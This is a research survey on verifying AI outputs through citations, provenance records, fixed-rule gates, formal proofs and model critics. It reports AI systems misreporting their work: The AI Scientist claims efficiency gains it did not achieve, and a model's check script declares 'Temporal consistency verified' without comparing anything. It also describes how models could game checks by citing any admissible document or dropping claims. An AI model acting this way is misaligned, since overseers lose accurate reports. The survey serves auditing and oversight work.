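A developer can instead require the model to fill in a fixed form, or schema, as it answers. According to *ClaimDB* (2026), AI companies enforce this with software that converts the schema into a grammar and, as the model writes, blocks any text that would break the grammar's rules. This guarantees that the output has the right fields, but not that their contents are true. Some agent software only instructs the model to use the schema, so the output may not follow it.

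A schema can include the argument as well as the evidence. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises and returns its verdict with a list of reasoning steps. Each step states a claim and cites the premises or earlier steps that support it. Steps cannot cite later steps, so the argument cannot be circular. GSN forbids loops for the same reason. If the structure is invalid, the program sends the error back to the model for one correction. Only 2 of 4,085 runs were still invalid after that.

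Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested a simpler format on medical questions. The model received a question and the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. It had to write each claim as a complete sentence, followed by a marker containing the name of a section and a short quotation from it. A program could then remove the markers to leave a readable answer, and store each claim with its quotation.

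The researchers gave 222 questions to 14 models. The table shows the results for four of the models, as percentages of all the claims each one made. A separate language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and its judgements on a sample closely matched those of two of the researchers.

| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support after a search for more quotations |
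|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models copied accurately but quoted too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation only recommended telling patients about the aspirin and did not mention the twelfth week. For the last column, the judging model searched the guideline sections that each model had received and often found the missing support there, so many of the faults were in the record and not in the answer. When the researchers explicitly asked for quotations that covered every point, most models improved, but a gap remained.

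When the model under review writes its own record, the record contains only what the model declares. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) studied models that explain why a program recommended certain credit cards. Each model writes an explanation and a list of claims that declares the evidence, names and numbers it used. If the explanation mentions a card or an amount that the list omits, a program that checks only the list will not detect it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using another model to find the claims in the answer itself, so a claim without a quotation counted as a failure.

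It is unclear whether models cite better while writing or afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four collections of questions and claims. On one fact-checking collection, citing while writing scored 94 per cent for correctness but included only 27 per cent of the expected citations, while adding citations afterwards scored 75 and 74 per cent respectively. On a collection of general questions, adding them afterwards was better on both measures. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. However, they mostly used a small model from 2024, and the larger models that Zhang and colleagues tested attached a quotation to nearly every claim with little trouble.

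### Sources and reasons that the model did not use

A quotation can support a claim even if the model did not use it to reach the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source to produce it. A model might answer from what it learned in training and then find a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, though current models may behave differently.

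A reviewer may want to know whether an answer is correct, or whether the model relied on the source it cites. Suppose a model remembers a drug dose from its training and cites a current guideline that gives the same dose. The citation is enough to check the answer. But if the guideline changes next year, the model may continue to give the old dose, which would surprise a reviewer who thought it was following the guideline. One way to test for reliance is to change the dose in the guideline passage and ask again. If the model gives the same answer, it probably did not rely on the passage.

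A safety case must give good reasons to believe that a system is safe, but these need not be the reasons its designers had in mind. Similarly, the rationale a model states in a record can be a sound argument even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Reviewers should therefore not use the rationale to predict what the model will do next.

Extraction and a search for missing quotations can show that support for an answer exists, but not that the model used it. *PaperTrail* finds a claim in a paper that means the same as one in the answer, and Zhang and colleagues' search found further support in text that the model had received.

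### Recording an agent's work with LEDGER

An agent may spend an hour editing files and running programs, then describe only a small part of that work in its final message. Kim and colleagues developed LEDGER, which runs alongside the agent and builds a record from the session. They tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

LEDGER first copies the session transcript and the notices that Codex sends at certain moments, such as when the user enters a prompt, before and after the agent uses a tool, and when the agent stops. Ordinary code then sorts the transcript into *Trace Records*, such as messages, commands and results, and links each one to its original line. If the code finds a line it does not recognise, it notes the gap instead of silently dropping the line.

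A language model called the tracer then builds two layers on top of these records. Each *Evidence Node* in the lower layer is one piece of work, such as a command with its output, or one object, such as a file or a plot. Each *Workflow Node* in the upper layer is a phase of the task, such as inspecting the data, making a change, testing it or stating a conclusion. The tracer connects the nodes with six types of link. The examples below come from Kim and colleagues' two case studies, one on air-quality data and one on adding a function to a software library.

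| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request shapes the design of the new function |
| uses | A step takes something as input | A script reads the air-quality data |
| produces | A step creates or changes something | The script creates a table of hourly averages |
| informs | A finding influences a later step | A look at the data file shapes the plan for cleaning it |
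| checked_by | A test examines a change or result | A test run examines the new function |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or decision | The table and plot justify the reported daily pattern |

A reviewer can start from the agent's conclusion and follow these links back to the original commands and files. In the software study, the agent's first version of the function passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, but LEDGER kept the two tests separate, so a reviewer could see that the first covered the function's main behaviour and the second covered the safeguard.

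The Trace Records deserve more trust than the nodes and links. Ordinary code produces the Trace Records, so the agent cannot remove a failed command from them just by leaving it out of its final message, though they still depend on Codex to supply a complete transcript. The nodes and links are a model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues warn that they may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. For example, the tracer identifies files from the text of commands and their output, so it could miss a file that a script opens without naming it there. The tracer also has to infer some links, including "supports", the one that matters most to a reviewer.

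Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the tracer was right. They suggest running it several times on the same session to see whether it produces the same links, and replacing its judgements with direct records of file use where possible. For now, LEDGER helps a reviewer find the relevant evidence, but the reviewer still has to read it.

### Why an action log is not enough

Suppose a log shows that an agent opened four papers and then wrote three claims. The log is consistent with any combination of the 12 possible links between a paper and a claim, including none. It also does not show whether a paper supports a claim, contradicts it or only mentions the same subject.

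Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the problem with The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana. In one project, the agent was supposed to reduce the computing needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 per cent more calculations and 18 per cent more time. The agent nevertheless reported "improved training efficiency". A log could record every experiment and result, but not why the agent treated higher accuracy as evidence of efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs to work out what had happened. Rerunning the agent would not have answered the question either, because it might have made different choices.

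Rasheed and colleagues therefore propose the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard. It requires a record that links each claim to its sources through explicit reasoning steps and marks whether each link supports or contradicts the claim. A reviewer should be able to check a claim using the report, the record and the cited sources, with much less effort than it took to produce the report. The standard has four measures, and the last column of the table gives their scores for an example report with three claims, four citations and two hidden contradictions.

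| Measure | How to calculate it | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources ÷ all claims | 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions between sources that the report discloses ÷ all such contradictions | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |
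| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim | Not given |

An agent could score 1 for coverage and 0 for soundness if it traced every claim to a real paper but none of the papers supported the claims they were cited for. The example does not quite fit the definition of contradiction transparency, because its two contradictions are between a source and a claim, not between two sources.

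The first two scores also depend on finding all the claims. If a report makes ten claims and six have complete paths, its coverage is 0.60. If the record leaves out three of the other four, coverage rises to 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86, although the report is no better. Contradiction transparency has a similar weakness. It counts only contradictions among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never looks for opposing evidence may have none to disclose.

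Rasheed and colleagues want agents to build and check the record as they work, because a later check cannot recover unrecorded reasoning. That would preserve more information, but a language model would still write many of the reasoning steps, which could be unfaithful in the same way that citations can. None of the four measures tests for this.

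## Checks that fixed rules can make

A fixed-rule check uses ordinary code to test a record, without a language model or any judgement. It can test only what someone has defined exactly, but it gives the same result for the same record every time and takes very little computing time. Gupta's program for checking explanations of credit card recommendations typically takes about nine millionths of a second to check a record with 14 claims.

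### Rules for accepting an official decision

Moghaddam proposes argument graphs for official decisions, in which a language model drafts the argument and a program determines whether it may enter the official record. Besides claims and evidence, the graph has nodes for rules (requirements from law or policy) and inferences (the patterns of reasoning that connect sub-claims to a larger claim). An assumption node holds a premise that the available evidence does not fully support. An uncertainty node qualifies a claim, for example with a level of confidence, but cannot replace the claim's evidence.

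The program evaluates Valid(AG, Π), where AG is the argument graph and Π is the set of policy rules in force. The graph is valid only if it meets all five conditions in the table below.

The last two columns show an invented example. A town pays a heating grant to residents with a household income of at most €1,500 a month and savings below €5,000, and its officials must verify each applicant's identity. The system first organises the case file into people, events and relationships, and searches for relevant documents. A model then drafts a graph with the top claim "The applicant is eligible for the grant", and the program finds five faults.

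| Condition | What it requires | Fault in the first draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence completeness | Every claim has at least one link to evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve | "Savings are below €5,000" has no evidence | The file contains no bank statement, so the model relabels the claim as an assumption, and an official approves it |
| Evidence admissibility | All evidence comes from authorised types of source that the system may use | "The applicant lives in the town" cites a social media page | The model cites the population register instead |
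| Rule coverage | The graph includes every sub-claim and step that policy demands for this kind of decision | There is no claim about identity | The model adds one, citing the record of a passport check |
| Non-contradiction | No claims directly conflict, unless the graph shows the conflict openly | One claim says the applicant lives alone, and another counts a partner's wages | An official confirms that the partner has moved out, and the model removes the wages |
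| Provenance completeness | Every node written by a model has a record of the model, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits | The income claim lacks a prompt version | The software adds it from its log |

When a draft fails, the program lists the violated conditions and returns the draft for repair. The system can search for documents again, prompt the model for a new draft or send the draft to a person to correct. Once the graph passes, the system stores it with its provenance.

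Suppose the repaired graph contains a claim that the household income is €1,420 and cites a letter from the applicant's employer. The letter confirms the job but does not mention the salary. Because the letter comes from an authorised source, the claim has the one piece of admissible evidence it needs, and the graph passes all five conditions. Moghaddam's central guarantee is that unsupported claims cannot enter the record without review, but under these conditions any claim linked to an admissible document counts as supported.

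The repair loop may encourage this fault. When the program reports that a claim has no evidence, the quickest repair is to attach any authorised document. Moghaddam's algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts, and the paper reports no experiment measuring how often models do this. Moghaddam acknowledges that exact rules can miss the circumstances of a particular case, and that a valid graph may apply an unfair policy.

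The town could tighten its rules by requiring every income claim to cite a payslip or a tax record. The employer's letter would then fail, but a payslip from three years ago would still pass.

### VERITYGATE's four gates

Gupta's program, VERITYGATE, includes a rule of this kind. Optimisation software chooses the credit cards, and a language model explains the choice. Four gates test the evidence, names and numbers that the model declares for each claim:

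1. Every item of evidence it cites exists in the software's output.
2. Every card or spending category it declares is on the list for this customer.
3. Every number it declares exactly matches an entry on a list of allowed numbers.
4. It cites the right type of evidence. A claim that a card justifies its annual fee, for example, must cite a break-even calculation.

The model gets one chance to correct the claims that fail. The program removes any that still fail, so the customer sees only claims that passed. Gupta tested three models on 150 explanations each, giving each model all the evidence and the lists of allowed names and numbers.

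| Model | Share of claims that passed, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair | Remaining failures that cited the wrong type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 | 652 of 672 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 | 753 of 763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 | 841 of 841 |

These figures do not measure how often the models said something false. After repair, Sonnet's 150 explanations contained no invented evidence or names among the declared items and only one disallowed number. Nearly all the remaining failures were at the fourth gate. The original prompt did not tell the models which type of evidence each type of claim needed, so they could learn this only from the error messages during repair. The rule was mostly reasonable, since a majority of three human raters agreed with 22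 of 25 rejections at this gate.

The table also shows why the share of passing claims can mislead. For Llama and Sonnet, the share rose slightly after repair, but the number of passing claims fell. A model can raise its share by dropping claims it cannot repair, which leaves the customer with less information.

The third gate compares numbers as text, so it rejects "2400.0" when the list contains "2400.00". In another sample of 25 claims, the program rejected four that all three raters accepted, mainly because of this fault. Comparing the numbers by value would fix it.

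The program can also make the opposite and more serious error of passing a claim it should reject. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list of allowed names, but the model had declared no names or numbers, so the program had nothing to test and passed the claim. Gupta acknowledges this limit. Two of the six claim types have no evidence requirement at the fourth gate, so a claim of either type with empty fields will pass, whatever its text says.

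Even when a declaration is complete, the program can accept a false claim, because it checks names and numbers separately. In Gupta's sample evidence, one card has an annual fee of $95.00 and a break-even figure of $1,267.00. If a model's output gave the fee as $1,267.00 and cited the break-even calculation, the claim would pass all four gates.

### Numbers that carry their source

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) closes part of this gap by tying each number to a single database entry. The model wraps the number in a tag that contains the entry's identifier, and the entry gives the indicator, country, year, value and unit. Before the answer appears on screen, a program looks up the entry and compares the values. It adds a verification mark if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets neither, so it never looks verified, whereas VERITYGATE can pass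 a claim that declares nothing.

Someone has to decide how close a match must be, because an exact match makes sense for a drug dose but rounding is normal for economic growth. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.69201612823412 per cent, and the model wrote 5.69. The program displayed a warning because its policy required exact equality. Under a policy that allowed rounding to two decimal places, it would have verified the number. Other policies can allow a change of scale, such as thousands, or a small difference if the text includes a word such as "about".

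The rounding rule has a loophole because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the policy allows whole percentages, the official figure rounds to 6, so "6 per cent" passes. But "6.4 per cent" would also pass, because 6.4 rounds to 6. The policy should also limit how many decimal places the answer may show.

Solatorio proves that a number receives the mark only if it matches the tagged entry under the chosen policy. The proof does not cover the rest of the sentence. If the model wrote that Indonesia grew by 5.69 per cent and tagged the Philippine entry, the number would still match, though a reader who opened the entry's details could notice the mistake. In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69 per cent, and the program did not check the word "projected".

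The method does not yet cover numbers that a model calculates from others, so it could not have checked the misleading gain of 5.8 points in the earlier example about MATH scores. It also depends on models using the tags. Solatorio says early experiments were encouraging but gives no figures.

### A proof that a number is prime

In mathematics, code can check the argument as well as the items it cites. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that AI systems should return evidence that others can check without trusting the model, an approach they call TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results). In their first example, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime and then keeps asking for stronger evidence.

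The model first ran a short program that tried every possible divisor up to the square root, about 21,781, and answered yes. It then supplied a Pratt certificate, a form of proof published in 1975. A certificate for a number N consists of the prime factors of N − 1 and another number a, called the witness. In this case,

474,397,531 − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a = 46,305,020.

The checker confirms that aᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. It then divides the exponent N − 1 separately by each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 251, and confirms that none of the four resulting powers of a leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.

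The same method works by hand for N = 7. The prime factors of 6 are 2 and 3, and 3 can serve as the witness. When divided by 7, 3⁶ = 729 leaves a remainder of 1, but 3³ = 27 leaves 6 and 3² = 9 leaves 2. The powers from 3¹ to 3⁶ therefore all leave different remainders, which must be the numbers from 1 to 6 in some order. None of these remainders can share a factor with 7, because each can be multiplied by a power of 3 to leave a remainder of 1. So no number from 2 to 6 divides 7, and 7 is prime.

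A short program can easily check the large certificate. Bowers and Ludäscher write that a sceptic could do it with a pocket calculator, but that would be awkward because some of the multiplications produce 18-digit numbers. Trying every divisor is also quick for a number of this size. Such a certificate has an advantage for numbers with hundreds of digits, where trying every divisor would take far too long.

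The user then asked why the certificate proves anything. The model explained the theory in words, then wrote a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The model supplied the certificate, the general theorem that makes such certificates work, and the application of that theorem to this number. The theorem serves as the argument in a CAE record, so the kernel checks the step from evidence to claim as well as the arithmetic, and nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

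Readers still have to check that the proof concerns the number they asked about. One table in the paper prints the question as "Is 74,397,531 prime?", leaving out the first digit. That number is 3 × 24,799,177, so it is not prime. The Lean proof is correct, but it does not answer the question in the table.

### Ninety-two links in a legal argument

Bowers and Ludäscher's second example is *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case. Deborah Laufer sued a hotel company because its reservation website did not comply with disability law. The question was whether she was entitled to sue even though she had never intended to stay at the hotel. The model read 164 pages of legal briefs and produced a graph of 40 arguments with 52 attacks and 40 supporting links between them.

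When the user asked for a way to verify the graph's coherence, the model wrote a short Python script. The script confirms that both ends of all 92 links are arguments in the file, which is useful because a link to a missing argument would be an error. The next part is supposed to check that the links respect the order in which the lawyers filed their briefs. It identifies the brief each argument came from, but then prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing any of them. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to examine the code and the model's description of it, and to judge whether the check can be trusted.

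The model's output might well have failed a real test. It shows the most heavily attacked argument as Laufer's claim that she personally experienced discrimination, which comes from her brief of 2 August 2023. Four of the five attacks on it come from the hotel company's opening brief, filed on 5 June. These links may be sound, because a lawyer can answer an argument before the other side files it, but a rule that briefs can attack only earlier ones would have rejected them. The script also gets the filing order wrong, putting a brief that disability organisations filed on 9 August before Laufer's own.

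According to the model's output, 19 arguments favoured the hotel company and 21 favoured Laufer, so the case was close. These totals are the number of arguments in the two briefs on each side (11 + 8 and 10 + 11), so a side could raise its total by splitting one argument into three.

Other software can calculate which arguments survive, given all the attacks in the graph. Even a correct calculation depends on a model's judgement that one passage attacks another, whereas in the prime example the kernel checked the equivalent step. A fixed rule could at least search the briefs for the passages that the model quoted, but the published script does not do this.

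The same model wrote both the graph and the script that was supposed to check it. Changing the filing dates would not have changed the script's result. Anyone who uses such a script should first run it on a record with a deliberate fault.

### What a correct proof leaves to trust

If the code works, a passing check guarantees that the record has the property the code tests. When a question is in ordinary language, someone also has to translate it into a formal statement, and a proof of that statement can be valid even if the translation is wrong.

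Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, used 120 questions about data tables to measure how often this translation goes wrong. Ordinary software fetched the values, a language model proposed a proof of the answer, and Lean checked it. When Ren supplied the formal statement of each question, the system answered all 120 correctly. Without a formal statement or proof, the same model with the same tools answered 114 correctly. Some of the improvement came from the supplied statements, which settled ambiguities. For example, when asked which "time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude, the model without a formal statement gave the time of day instead of the date.

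When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to translate the questions itself, it mistranslated four, or 3.3 per cent, and Lean accepted a proof for each. Ren reports 1.7 per cent for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus attempted only the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or failed to finish, so that figure holds only if Opus would have made no mistakes on the other 111.

One of the mistranslated questions asked for the average prominence (height above the surrounding land) of mountain peaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that are at least 3,000 metres high. The model's formal statement left out the country, although the model had recorded in its notes that it was filtering by country. Lean therefore verified an average that included peaks elsewhere, about 2,346 metres instead of 2,606. Ren suggests that a program could compare such notes with the formal statement, which would catch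 this mistake but not one that also appeared in the notes.

Ren's system also relies on rules for interpreting each table, such as a rule that the "name" column identifies the crater in each row. Lean takes these rules as given, so a wrong rule, like a wrong value in the table, can lead to a wrong answer that passes verification.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* proposes a way to list what each proof takes on trust. Lean lets authors fill a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", so a file can pass even though part of it proves nothing. Under the proposal, a certificate is valid only if the kernel accepts it and a second check finds no such gaps and no undeclared assumptions. The paper sorts the assumptions into four tiers:

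- Lean's own basic axioms;
- standard mathematics that the authors have not yet proved in Lean;
- assumptions about cryptography and related software;
- judgements by a model or a person.

Further work could prove the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions, but not the judgements. The paper's software relies on five judgements, including that a program has divided an answer into claims correctly and that a passage supports or contradicts a claim.

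A proof that rests on no assumptions can still give people less protection than they expect. The paper's proofs about its rules for a file-handling agent do not use even Lean's basic axioms. In a test with deliberately unsafe actions, a system using these rules blocked 67 per cent of them, compared with 28 per cent for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The proofs were correct, but the definition of a safe action did not rule out the other 33 per cent. The log of missed actions made it possible to identify which conditions to add to the definition.

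The paper's check on written answers depends more on judgement. It blocks an answer if the evidence contradicts too much of it or supports too little. In a test, it blocked all 264 answers in which the researchers had inserted a contradiction, and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of 203 unaltered answers. GPT-5 supplied the scores, and Lean guarantees only the arithmetic that turns them into a decision. A simpler rule that used only GPT-5's contradiction scores blocked 97.7 per cent of the altered answers and 4.4 per cent of the unaltered ones, so most of the success came from GPT-5's judgement. If GPT-5 had missed a contradiction, the answer could have passed with a valid certificate.

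## Checking whether the evidence supports the claim

In the heating-grant example, an employer's letter passed all five rules even though it did not mention the applicant's salary. A support check determines whether the cited document supports the claim. A person or a language model has to judge this, because a source can express the same fact in many ways, and whether it supports a claim often depends on background knowledge found in neither the source nor the claim.

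### Kinds of support

Many checkers return only "supported" or "not supported". *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes seven labels for claims in legal answers. The table applies them to the grant file. In every row but the last, the evidence is an invented payslip showing that the applicant earned €1,420 in November 2026.

| Label | Meaning | Claim in the grant file |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the case meets any conditions the source sets | The applicant earned €1,420 in November |
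| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source by a step that someone can state | The applicant's pay in November was below €1,500 |
| Partial support | The source supports a narrower claim, or only part of this one | The household's income in November was €1,420 |
| Contradiction | The source shows that the claim is false | The applicant had no paid work in November |
| No address | The source covers the subject but is silent on the claim | The applicant receives a yearly bonus |
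| Out of scope | The source does not apply, for example because of its date | The applicant's income was low enough for the 2024 grant |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none settles the question | The applicant lives alone (the population register and a tenancy agreement disagree) |

Partial support is easy to mistake for full support. The payslip is genuine and contains the exact figure in the claim, but it doesn't show a partner's wages, which could take the household over the limit. The simplest fix is to narrow the claim to the applicant's own pay and look for evidence about the rest of the household's income.

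Taranukhin and Shwartz give a legal example with more at stake. Someone who has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who reads the model's answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

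Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on 18 short answers containing 42 claim-source pairs. They wrote the answers themselves and designed the faulty ones to cite real, relevant sources. The test shows that the labels can distinguish a citation that supports its claim from one that is merely real, but it doesn't show how often AI systems confuse the two.

A claim inferred from a source needs an argument as well as the source. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat", which supports the claim that an animal sat on the mat, provided that cats are animals. Nobody would dispute that assumption, but other assumptions matter more. In another example, an AI system gives a company's reported "total revenue" of $847.2 million as its "revenue", which may not be the figure the user had in mind. If the user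 asks whether the company is doing well, no passage can settle the question until someone decides what "doing well" means.

A CAE record can state such an assumption as a side-claim, so readers know what to question. Sarkar and colleagues warn that adding side-claims could go on without end, because almost any inference has some unstated premise. A sensible record would include the premise about revenue and leave out the premise that cats are animals. Sarkar and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can apply finer labels consistently.

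### GANDR's drafter and critic

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a support check into *GANDR*, a system that answers legal questions. The system uses one language model as both drafter and critic.

1. A search program supplies the eight passages that best match the question.
2. The drafter writes an answer in five labelled blocks: the conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation of the rule, its application to the facts, and the conclusion again. Every claim in the explanation and the application must end with the identifier of a passage.
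3. A fixed-rule check confirms that the five blocks are in order and that neither conclusion is empty.
4. The critic receives the question, the passages and the finished draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into separate claims, compares each with its cited passage, and marks it supported, partial, unsupported or miscited.
5. If the draft passed the fixed-rule check, GANDR releases it with the critic's verdicts attached, whatever they are. If not, the drafter tries again with the critic's instructions. After three failed rounds, GANDR returns the last draft marked as a failure.

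The critic does not see the drafter's reasoning, because a model that reads a justification may simply accept it. The systems that Qian and colleagues used for comparison included one that planned, drafted, reviewed and rewrote each answer in a single shared context. Its drafting step often corrupted the passage identifiers, and its reviewing step approved the corrupted versions.

In one example, a user asks whether a contract covers ownership of intellectual property from a joint marketing arrangement. One claim in the draft is that either party may end the contract for a material breach. The critic marks this claim partial because the cited clause mentions breach but not "either party". The critic marks a second claim, that the contract does not address ownership of intellectual property, as unsupported. The draft cites a clause about sharing revenue for that claim.

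That second claim answers the user's question, and GANDR released the draft anyway. The critic was right that a clause about revenue cannot support the claim, but no other single clause could either. To show that a contract does not mention a subject, someone has to read the whole contract. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not yet handle negative claims well.

#### What the measurements credit to the critic

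The researchers compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 legal questions. Their strict score counts an answer as correct only if Claude Opus 4.7 judges its conclusion to be right and every citation matches a retrieved passage. The score does not measure whether the passages support the claims. The table compares GANDR with the strongest alternative, a single call to the same model with the same five-block format.

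| Model | Single call, strict score | GANDR, strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 74.1% | 77.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 76.8% | 80.0% |

Qian and colleagues do not credit the critic with this improvement. In 912 of 925 runs with Nemotron, GANDR released the first draft, and in the other 13 no rewrite passed. Some of the lead may come from the prompts, since the single call included a self-check list that GANDR's drafter did not have. When the researchers released a draft only if at least 95 per cent of its claims passed the support check, the strict score fell from 70.8 to 48.1 per cent. The check was not reliable enough for this threshold, so the system rewrote nearly every answer, and the rewriting made the answers worse.

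The critic's value therefore depends on how accurate its verdicts are. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing those verdicts, and agreed on 131. Among these 131, the annotators also questioned 80 per cent of the claims that the critic flagged, and the critic flagged 88 per cent of the claims that the annotators questioned. It was much worse at identifying what was wrong, and chose the same label as the annotators only 46 per cent of the time.

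The 88 per cent figure probably overstates how many weak claims the critic would catch in ordinary use. The researchers took 37 claims from each of the critic's four labels, so it had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. The published rates imply that the annotators questioned 77 of 96 flagged claims and 11 of the 35 that the critic had passed. If the critic passed 80 of every 100 claims in ordinary use and its error rates stayed the same, about 25 of those 80 would be weak, along with 16 of the 20 it flagged. It would then catch only 16 of 41 weak claims, or 39 per cent. A flag is still a good reason to examine a claim, but checking only flagged claims could miss many weak ones.

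### Scoring the points for and against a claim

A model can also generate arguments for and against a claim before a program decides between them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) prompt a model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. The model can then generate further arguments for and against each of those. In a separate step, the model scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. The claim also starts with a base score, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate.

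A formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores. Let v₀ be the claim's base score, s the strength of its supporters and a the strength of its attackers. The final score is

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if the supporters are stronger, or  
v₀ − v₀(a − s) if the attackers are stronger.

If the two sides are equal, the claim keeps its base score. With a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6, the supporters lead by 0.2. The distance from 0.5 up to 1 is also 0.5, and the claim moves a fifth of the way:

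0.5 + (1 − 0.5)(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

If the two strengths were swapped, the claim's score would fall to 0.4. The program treats any claim that scores above 0.5 as true, so it would accept the claim in the first case and reject it in the second.

A score of 0.6 does not mean that the claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true, because the inputs are a model's ratings of its own arguments. Freedman and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.5 without testing whether another would work better. The final score does not show how strong the arguments were. A claim with one supporting and one attacking argument scores 0.5 whether both are rated 0.9 or both are rated 0.1, so a serious dispute can get the same score as a claim with almost no evidence on either side.

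Repetition can raise the score too. DF-QuAD gives several supporters a combined strength of one minus the product of their shortfalls, so two at 0.8 have a strength of

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96.

Adding a second supporter at 0.8 to the earlier example would raise the claim from 0.6 to 0.68, even if that supporter only repeated the first in different words.

The base score can matter more than the arguments. In one of the paper's examples, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the base score was about 0.71. The score therefore already favoured "true", and the model's arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

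The method did not make models more accurate overall. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly whether each claim was true, and between 74 and 83 per cent of the time with the four versions of the argument method. Results for smaller models were mixed. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

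Freedman and colleagues value the method mainly because a user can see and contest what produced the verdict. In one example, the program wrongly rejected a claim because an attacking argument had a score of 0.9. If a user spotted the fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, the program would accept the claim. The researchers prove that under DF-QuAD, raising a supporting argument's score never lowers the claim's score, and raising an attacking argument's score never increases it. A correction therefore can't move the claim's score in the wrong direction, but a user could just as easily lower the score of a sound objection.

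The verdict follows from the arguments and scores shown, whereas the reasons a model gives for a direct answer may not be the ones that produced it. But the model writes the arguments from memory and cites no sources, so in a CAE record they would be further claims that need evidence. The researchers suggest adding retrieved documents in future work.

### Language models as reviewers of whole arguments

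A support check compares one claim with its evidence. Reviewing a whole assurance case also means judging whether all the claims together are enough. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four published GSN cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving system. They made each of Kelly's four review steps a separate task and tried three kinds of prompt. They ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

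One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the average usefulness ratings when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example of a human review.

| Model | Finding the claims and evidence | Checking the form | Checking that the explanation is sufficient | Criticising the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
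| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the four models were most useful for checking form, and ordinary code can do much of that checking exactly. All four did worst at judging whether the explanation was sufficient, partly because they criticised the cases for relying on documents that the researchers had not given the models.

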